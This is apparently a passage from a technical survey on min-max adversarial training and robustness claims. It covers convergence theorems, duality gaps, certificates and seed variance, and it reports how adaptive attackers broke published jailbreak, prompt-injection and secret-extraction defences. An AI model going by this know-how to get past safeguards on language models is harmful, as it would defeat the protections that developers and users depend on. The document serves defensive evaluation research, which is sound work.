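Another approach is to look for structure in what the networks compute. A game has *hidden convexity* if it is convex-concave in the players' outputs, although not in the weights that produce them. Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, write each player's loss as

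ℓ(θ₁, θ₂) = h(χ₁(θ₁), χ₂(θ₂)),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights, χ₁ and χ₂ are the maps from weights to outputs, and the game in terms of the outputs is monotone. Permuted copies cause no difficulty here because they have the same outputs. If the game is strongly monotone in the outputs, those outputs are unique at a Nash equilibrium even though many settings of the weights produce them.

Their method requires the Jacobian of each χ to have full rank, so that a player can move its outputs in any direction by adjusting its weights. This condition fails at a = b = 0 in the previous section's example, where the product of two weights a and b should equal 1. The loss (ab − 1)² is convex in the output ab, but small changes in the weights at that point have no first-order effect on the output, so the gradient is zero even though the loss is 1.

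Plain gradient training also distorts the game between the outputs. If a player has one weight and one output, a small gradient step on the weight moves the output by the gradient with respect to the output, multiplied by (χ′)². This factor differs between players and changes during training. Sakos and colleagues divide it out, so that in the limit of small steps the outputs follow the gradients of the hidden game. With exact gradients and a strongly monotone hidden game, their method converges geometrically. With noisy gradients, its error falls like 1/t, where t is the number of steps. If the hidden game is only monotone, the guaranteed rate is 1/√t and applies to an average over the steps. In their rock-paper-scissors example, where a small network chooses each player's probabilities, the method finds the equilibrium of 1/3 for each move.

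### The theorem for wide two-layer networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that ordinary alternating gradient steps are enough if both networks are wide. Each player is a network with one hidden layer, and the objective has the form

I₁(outputs of x) + I₂(outputs of both) − I₃(outputs of y),

where I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex and I₂ is linear in each player's outputs. The weights start as random Gaussian numbers with suitably small variances. If the hidden layers are wide enough and a Nash equilibrium exists, training converges to one exponentially fast with high probability.

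The proof relies on a two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which a player whose gradient is small must be close to its best reply:

‖∇ₓf(x, y)‖² ≥ 2m₁(f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)),

‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖² ≥ 2m₂(max over y′ of f(x, y′) − f(x, y)).

Adding the two shows that the duality gap is at most ‖∇ₓf‖²/(2m₁) + ‖∇ᵧf‖²/(2m₂). For example, if m₁ and m₂ are 0.01 and both gradients have norm 0.01, the gap is at most 0.01. This guarantee is much stronger than in the previous game, where the gap was infinite despite a small gradient.

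Each m is the strong convexity in that player's outputs multiplied by the square of the smallest singular value of its Jacobian. That singular value measures how easily the weights can change the outputs in the least responsive direction, and it could shrink towards zero during training. The proof prevents this in three stages:

1. A wide random network starts with its smallest singular value well above zero.
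2. The value stays above zero as long as the weights remain within some radius of their starting point.
3. Sufficient width keeps the total distance travelled below that radius, so training never leaves the safe region.

The required width grows like μ²n³/d, apart from constants and logarithms, where n is the number of training samples, d is the input dimension and μ is the strong convexity in the outputs. With 1,000 samples, 1,000 input dimensions and μ = 1, this gives about a million hidden units and a billion first-layer weights in each network. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 input values, it gives about 40 billion hidden units and 125 trillion first-layer weights. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis contrast this cubic growth with plain minimisation, where a width proportional to n is enough.

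The proof also uses a much smaller step size for the minimiser, m₂²/(18L³), than for the maximiser, 1/L. With L = 1 and m₂ = 0.1, the minimiser's step size is 1,800 times smaller, so the maximiser nearly solves its own problem before the minimiser moves much.

### Does the theorem fit adversarial training?

The network in the theorem is much simpler than those used in practice. It has one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU, although Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis expect the result to extend to it. They identify depth as the main gap, since practical networks have many layers of fixed width.

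The form of the objective is a larger obstacle for adversarial training. In the theorem, each network processes a fixed set of inputs, and the players interact only through the networks' outputs. But an attacker in adversarial training changes the inputs of the defender's network, so the defender's output depends on both players and the objective doesn't separate into one map for each player.

The objective does separate if the attacker chooses from a finite list of changed images. The defender's outputs are then its scores on every image in the list, and the attacker's outputs are the probabilities with which it picks them. The expected loss is convex in the scores and linear in the probabilities. But the list is enormous. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can only go up or down by the full budget, one image has 2³⁰⁷² changed versions. The defender would need enough weights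 to adjust its scores on all of them independently. The theorem for wide networks also requires the interaction to be linear in the scores, which it is not.

A second theorem in the same paper covers a game in which two players each choose the input to their own fixed network with random weights. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis relate the theorem to adversarial attacks. In an attack on a trained classifier, however, only one player chooses an input, the network's weights are no longer random, and the size of the change to the input is limited. The theorem also requires at least 256 hidden units per input value, or 786,432 for a CIFAR-10 image.

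Preference training for language models fits hidden convexity better. With a KL penalty, the preference game has a unique equilibrium policy, and the players' networks interact only through their policies. But a model with 7 billion weights still cannot meet the full-rank condition, because it cannot independently adjust the probabilities of 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers. At most, it could meet the condition on a much smaller set of answers, such as those sampled during training.

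### Playing against a limited attacker

If equilibrium against a perfect adversary is too hard to reach, a developer can replace the adversary with a specific attack algorithm A, such as ten gradient steps from a given starting point. The model then minimises

g(x) = f(x, A(x)),

which is a function of x alone. If g is smooth, gradient descent finds a point with gradient ε in about 1/ε² steps, whatever the curvature of f in y. The gradient must include the effect of x on the attack. Standard adversarial training omits this part.

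The result can depend heavily on the attack. In the (x − y)² game from the first section, the best choice is x = 0, with a worst-case loss of 1. Suppose the attacker takes ten gradient steps of size 0.1 on y. Each step multiplies the distance between x and y by 1.2 until y stops at an end of the interval [−1, 1], so ten steps multiply the distance by up to 6.2.

| Attacker's starting point | Choice that minimises g | Loss under this attack | True worst-case loss |
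|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | x = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y = 0.5 | x = 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| the better of y = −0.5 and y = 0.5 | x = 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the attack starts at 0.5, training moves the model to x = 0.5. The attacker's gradient is zero there, so the attack never moves and the model appears perfectly robust. The training problem has a unique solution that gradient descent reaches, but this solution exploits a flaw in the attack. Using two starting points removes the flaw, and g then equals the true worst-case loss for every x. A random starting point also helps if the attack takes enough steps to reach an end of the interval almost every time. The expected loss it finds is then about 1 + 3x², which is again lowest at x = 0.

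A developer can also train against a fixed list of attacks, such as saved attackers from earlier rounds. If the opponent chooses probabilities over the list, the objective is linear in those probabilities, which is the tractable case in the first table. Training can then reach a first-order equilibrium in polynomial time. At such a point, no small change to the weights improves the model to first order against the opponent's current mixture, and no attack on the list does more damage than that mixture. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside the list or rule out better models in distant parts of weight space.

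Another option is to change what counts as a solution. Kalavasis and colleagues mention recent work that avoids the hardness results by using alternatives that resemble correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal coordinates the players' choices. But such a solution is a distribution over pairs of models and attacks, so a developer who wants to deploy one model still has to choose it from that distribution.

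## What may be claimed about a model's robustness after min-max training?

Some claims about robustness concern only the trained model, and a developer can test them without knowing whether training reached an equilibrium. Claims about the training problem as a whole need support from either the theory in the earlier sections or repeated training runs.

| Claim | What would establish it | Needs an equilibrium? |
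|---|---|---|
| This attacker succeeds against this model 2% of the time | enough trials | no |
| This model resists every attack in a given set | an upper bound on the worst case over that set | no |
| Training has converged | a small duality gap | yes, at least approximately |
| No better defender exists | proof that every other defender has an equally bad worst case | yes |
| Retraining would give the same robustness | proof that training always reaches the same worst case, or many runs | yes, and a unique one if the weaknesses must match too |

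Users care most about the second claim, which concerns the worst case for a trained model x₀, max over y of f(x₀, y). This value depends only on x₀, so the claim can hold even if the training run never converged. The safety theorem for Self-RedTeam derives a claim of this kind from an equilibrium, but a direct bound on the worst case would also suffice.

The usual way to prove that no defender has a lower worst-case loss is to find a mixture of attacks on which every defender's average loss is at least as high as this defender's worst-case loss. This defender and that mixture then form a Nash equilibrium, as x = 0 and the even mixture of −1 and 1 do in the (x − y)² game.

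If retraining always finds a minimax solution, the resulting models are equally robust in the sense that they have the same worst-case loss, but they could still fail on different attacks. A developer who wants to reuse a list of weaknesses compiled before retraining therefore needs every solution to behave the same way, which is a stronger requirement than a unique minimax value.

### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

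For any particular attack y₁,

f(x₀, y₁) ≤ max over y of f(x₀, y).

A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least as bad as what the attack found, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better one may exist. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training has the same problem, because its inner search only approximates the best attack and training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

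Sampling adds a second, smaller uncertainty. If an attacker fails in all of 300 independent trials, its true success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. An attacker with a success rate of exactly 1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. More trials narrow the estimate for this attacker but don't measure how often a different one would succeed.

KataGo, the Go program from an earlier section, shows how large the difference can be. Its developer added positions from a known attack to its training, after which the program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then continued training that attacker against the defended program. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, and the extra training took 8% of the compute used for the defence.

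The final attacker from a min-max run is a particularly weak test of robustness. The defender has just trained against it, so the attacker's success rate should be low whether or not the defender is robust to anything else. If training cycles instead of converging, the defender may have lost its resistance to earlier attackers.

### A table of three attackers and three defenders

Suppose a run produces attackers (A) and defenders (D) in the order A1, D1, A2, D2, A3, D3. The numbers below are invented attack success rates, in per cent.

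| Attacker | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| A2 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| A3 | 50 | 45 | 15 |
| Worst case | 50 | 60 | 80 |

Each defender does well against the attacker it has just trained against, so the training log shows failure rates of only 10%, 10% and 15%. But each fails at least half the time against some other attacker. The final defender, D3, has the worst result because it no longer handles A1 well. If one of the three had to be deployed, D1 would be the best choice.

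The duality gap of the final pair is the difference between the best any attacker can do against D3 and the best any defender can do against A3:

80 − 15 = 65 percentage points.

Mixtures of checkpoints do better. If each side picks one of its checkpoints with equal probability, the best attacker against the defenders' mixture is A1, which succeeds (10 + 60 + 80)/3 = 50% of the time. The best defender against the attackers' mixture is D1, which limits their success rate to (10 + 50 + 50)/3 ≈ 36.7%. The gap is therefore about 13.3 percentage points.

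It falls to zero if the defender uses D1 half the time and D2 and D3 a quarter of the time each, while the attacker uses A1 and A2 a quarter of the time each and A3 half the time. Against this mixture of defenders, the three attackers succeed at the same rate:

- A1: 10/2 + 60/4 + 80/4 = 40
- A2: 50/2 + 10/4 + 50/4 = 40
- A3: 50/2 + 45/4 + 15/4 = 40

The attackers' mixture also succeeds 40% of the time against every defender, so neither side can gain by switching, and the value of this small game is 40%. The final pair's gap of 65 points has two parts. D3's worst case is 40 points above that value, and the best defender against A3 limits its success rate to 15%, which is 25 points below it.

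A zero gap here applies only to the six checkpoints. Suppose someone trains a fourth attacker that succeeds 70% of the time against all three defenders. The gap at the old equilibrium rises from 0 to 70 − 40 = 30 points, and every defender's worst case is at least 70%. Cross-testing saved checkpoints can expose forgetting, but it can't show that a defender is robust to attackers the run never produced.

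### Published defences against adapted attackers

In the largest test of this kind, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*) chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

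| Defence | Earlier or fixed test | Adapted attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Two defences based on prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| A model trained to resist injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| The most resistant of four filters | – | 71% |

One of the 12 is a detector that its developers fine-tuned with a minimax objective. They reported that it caught almost every attack, but Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case. This shows that a minimax objective in a paper's method section is no evidence about worst-case performance. It doesn't refute minimax training in general, since the detector was originally trained against only an approximate opponent.

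More than 500 people took part in a competition against some of the defences. On a selected subset of cases, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. At best, it shows that a serious attempt to break the defence failed.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the quality of the attack used to test it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked three models, each with four deterministic defences, and the models refused at most 2% of the harmful requests. In a separate check on one model and one defence, their attack succeeded 88% of the time with a limited budget and 99.3% with five times as many steps. When they ran the same limited search against the undefended model and then tried the results on the defended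 one, the attack succeeded only 8% of the time, so a developer who tested only this way would have reported 92% robustness.

Three defences that randomly change the input still withstood attack in 62% to 88% of cases. Chen and colleagues don't believe these numbers. They argue that randomness makes successful attacks harder to find, but not rare.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before it was sent, let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. That puts this attacker's success rate against the filter below about 0.02%. A program can search a response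 for a known secret, but there is no comparably simple check for harmful advice in general.

These studies mostly tested defences that don't come from attacker-defender co-training. The evidence for co-trained models is more limited. For instance, the low attack success rates against GPT-5.6 came from an attacker that OpenAI had not retrained against that model.

### How much robustness varies between runs

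If training reached a unique solution, repeating it with another random seed would give a model with the same behaviour. Results for image classifiers are encouraging. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) repeated two kinds of adversarial training four times each on CIFAR-10. Under the attack that limits the change to each pixel, accuracy averaged 43.1% for one and 39.2% for the other, with standard deviations of 0.61 and 0.74 points. *RobustBench* (2020) reports that rerunning AutoAttack on the same model with new seeds hardly changes the result, so test noise is small too. However, networks with equal accuracy may fail on different images.

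Certified robustness can vary far more than accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST in the ordinary way, without attacks. Their accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Le and Cao then used a verification program to try to prove, for each of 100 images, that changing each pixel by at most 0.007 would not alter the network's answer. The program succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation between networks of 28.9 points. Because it had only five minutes per image, part of this spread may reflect how hard a network is to verify rather than how easy it is to attack. Even so, ordinary training evidently does very little to determine a network's worst-case performance.

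For language models, the best evidence concerns ordinary safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse 3,212 adversarial prompts.

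| What differs between two models | Correlation of failures across prompts | Strongest of 91 attack templates stays the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the safety training | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Seed of the pretraining | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Pretraining data and seed | 0.779 | – |

Changing the pretraining seed alters a model's weaknesses nearly as much as changing both the seed and the data. Even reusing the seed doesn't reproduce them. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and the three runs correlated at only 0.844, because tiny differences in how the hardware computes had made training diverge.

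How often a model fails is a separate question from which prompts it fails on. The dataset accounts for about half of the variation between models in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for about a third, and the safety-training seed for the rest. Comparing two datasets with only one model per dataset ranks them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

A small number of seeds can also reverse a published ranking. *Model immunization* is meant to make a released model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two such methods, RepNoise and BECON, by how harmful the model is after an attempt at retraining, where lower is better. In one setting, RepNoise scores 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 with three seeds, and BECON scores 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. RepNoise is well ahead on the first seed, but BECON is ahead on the other two. The averages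 differ by 6.8 points, less than the difference's standard error of about 8.6, so three seeds are too few to tell which method is better on average, though they do show that RepNoise's scores vary much more between seeds.

None of these language-model studies trained an attacker alongside the defender. The closest result for co-training is the AdvGRPO ablation in an earlier section, where results varied much more across seeds when the attacker was not trained in advance. Even close agreement between runs would be only weak evidence of a unique solution, since all the runs could share a blind spot.

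### Certificates

A certificate gives an upper bound on the worst-case error. It proves that no attack in a stated set, even one nobody has thought of, can change the model's answer.

One kind relies on the network's Lipschitz constant L, which here limits how fast the class scores can change with the input. If the input moves by a distance r, the vector of scores moves by at most Lr, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·Lr. So if the winning score leads the next one by a margin m, the answer can't change as long as

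r < m/(√2·L).

With m = 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.35. Computing it takes one pass through the network.

This works poorly for an ordinary network. The simple bound on L is the product of the layers' constants, so ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which shrinks the radius in the example to about 0.0003. Developers therefore build networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1 and train them to produce large margins.

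*LipNeXt* (2026), which extends the approach to networks with a billion parameters, lists results for earlier designs. One with 136 million parameters labels 71.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and for 49.0% of images it is both correct and certified against any change of length up to 108/255, or about 0.42. Changing every pixel value by 8/255, the usual limit in adversarial training, is a change of length 1.74, well outside the certified radius. The certificate proves resistance to a different and, in this respect, smaller set of attacks than those used in adversarial training, and the network is less accurate on ordinary images than typical adversarially trained ones.

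Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves that a model's prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified region. The standard measure therefore counts only images that the model labels correctly and for which that label can be certified. This measure is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a network has 60% certified accuracy and 70% accuracy under attack for the same set of attacks, its true robust accuracy lies between 60% and 70%.

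For language models, the certified sets are still tiny. Chen and colleagues smoothed a GPT-4o safety detector by averaging its verdict over random changes to the prompt. This guaranteed detection of harmful prompts against changes to 2.02 tokens on average. A smoothed Llama-3-8B detector reached 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the prompt. Real attackers can rewrite the whole prompt, which neither guarantee covers.

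Le and Cao object to training several networks and keeping the one with the best certificates, because this treats the random seed as a setting to tune. The objection applies to claims about a training method, but not to the claim that a particular model resists particular attacks on particular inputs, since that claim doesn't depend on how the developer found the model. A claim about performance on new inputs needs a fresh test set. When Le and Cao split their images into halves, the networks' results on the two halves correlated at 96.6% or more for MNIST but as low as 31.1% for photographs of frost on Mars.

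### What a small residual proves

A *residual* measures how far a point is from satisfying the equilibrium conditions. Without constraints it is simply ‖F(z)‖. If F is strongly monotone with constant μ, the second section's estimate gives

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖F(z)‖/μ,

where z* is the only solution. Ji, Lan and Zhu (2026), in *Computation of Strong Solutions to Stochastic Variational Inequalities*, use this as one reason to judge methods by their residual.

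In a zero-sum game the residual also bounds exploitability. Strong monotonicity implies the previous section's two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with both constants equal to μ, so

gap(z) ≤ ‖F(z)‖²/(2μ).

For μ = 0.01 and ‖F(z)‖ = 0.01, the solution could be up to 1 away, but the players could gain at most 0.005 in total. The total gain equals this bound in the game f = (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y².

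Constraints require a different residual, because F need not vanish at a solution on the boundary. If x must lie in [0, 1] and the loss is (x + 1)²/2, the solution is x = 0, where the gradient is 1. Kha and Khanh (2018), in *Variational Inequalities Governed By Merely Continuous and Strongly Pseudomonotone Operators*, recall the standard remedy, which is to take a gradient step, return to the nearest allowed point P(z − F(z)), and measure the movement:

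‖z − z*‖ ≤ ((L + 1)/μ)·‖z − P(z − F(z))‖,

where L is now the Lipschitz constant of F. In the example, L = μ = 1. At x = 0 the movement is zero, which correctly identifies the solution. At x = 0.1 it is 0.1, so the bound is 0.2 and the true distance is 0.1.

None of these bounds applies to a neural network, because strong monotonicity does not hold over the whole weight space for any μ above zero. Measurements suggest that it also fails along paths that training takes. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) checked whether gradients during ordinary training had a positive inner product with the direction away from the endpoint of an earlier run, as strong monotonicity would require if that endpoint were a solution. The inner product was mostly positive on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, but its sum over training was negative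 for GPT-2 and for an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

Tran and colleagues also found that the GPT-2 model's gradients hardly shrank during training and the ImageNet model's gradients grew, although both models kept improving. So a large residual gradient doesn't show that a model is bad.

Some networks can't have a small residual. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) considers networks trained with weight decay, a squared penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², in which some layers compute the same thing when all their weights w are multiplied by a positive number, as happens with normalisation layers. The gradient of the main loss then has no component along w, so it can't cancel the penalty's gradient, λw, and the total gradient has length at least λ‖w‖. With λ = 0.0005 and ‖w‖ = 20, the length is at least 0.01, however good the model is.

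Without weight decay, a developer could make the part of the residual that comes from w as small as desired without making the model any more robust. For example, multiplying w by 100 leaves the network's outputs unchanged and divides the gradient with respect to w by 100. Even a residual of exactly zero proves only a first-order equilibrium.

### What a developer should report

An attack success rate means little without the attacker's budget, since the attacker needs only one success, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out in its survey of safety evaluation. The most useful way to report robustness is a curve of the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts, together with the compute used to train the attacker and what the attacker knew about the defence. Tseng and colleagues set a good example in their Go experiments by reporting each attacker's compute and how its win rate changes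 when the defender searches more positions per move.

Evaluators should train at least some new attackers against the frozen final model, from several starting points, and report the best attacker's result, rather than the average, as the headline figure. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) is a good example because it uses only adversaries that know the defence and marks the one safeguard for which its budget was too small. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also records how much useful work the defended system still does, because a model that refuses everything passes any test that measures only attack success.

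For a co-trained model, the developer should publish the full table of saved attackers against saved defenders, with each defender's worst case and the duality gap. Most of the compute goes to generating responses. With ten checkpoints per side and 500 attempts per pair, the table requires 50,000 attempts. Averages over attackers are not a substitute because they can obscure a high failure rate against a particular attacker. In the table above, D3's failure rate averages about 48% but is 80% against A1.

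Claims about a training method should be based on several complete training runs and should report each run's result, the standard deviation and the rule for choosing the released model. If pretraining is too expensive to repeat, the claim should be limited to the base model used. Chang and colleagues found variation in which attacks work, and repeating only the safety training with new seeds misses most of it.

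A developer who reports a uniqueness or convergence result that relies on a penalty should also report the penalty's strength β, the reference policy and the scale of the rewards. The developer should then remove the attacker's penalty and attack the trained model again, because the equilibrium of a penalised game can include harmful answers. Repeating the training and the attack at two or three values of β would show how much the penalty reduces robustness.
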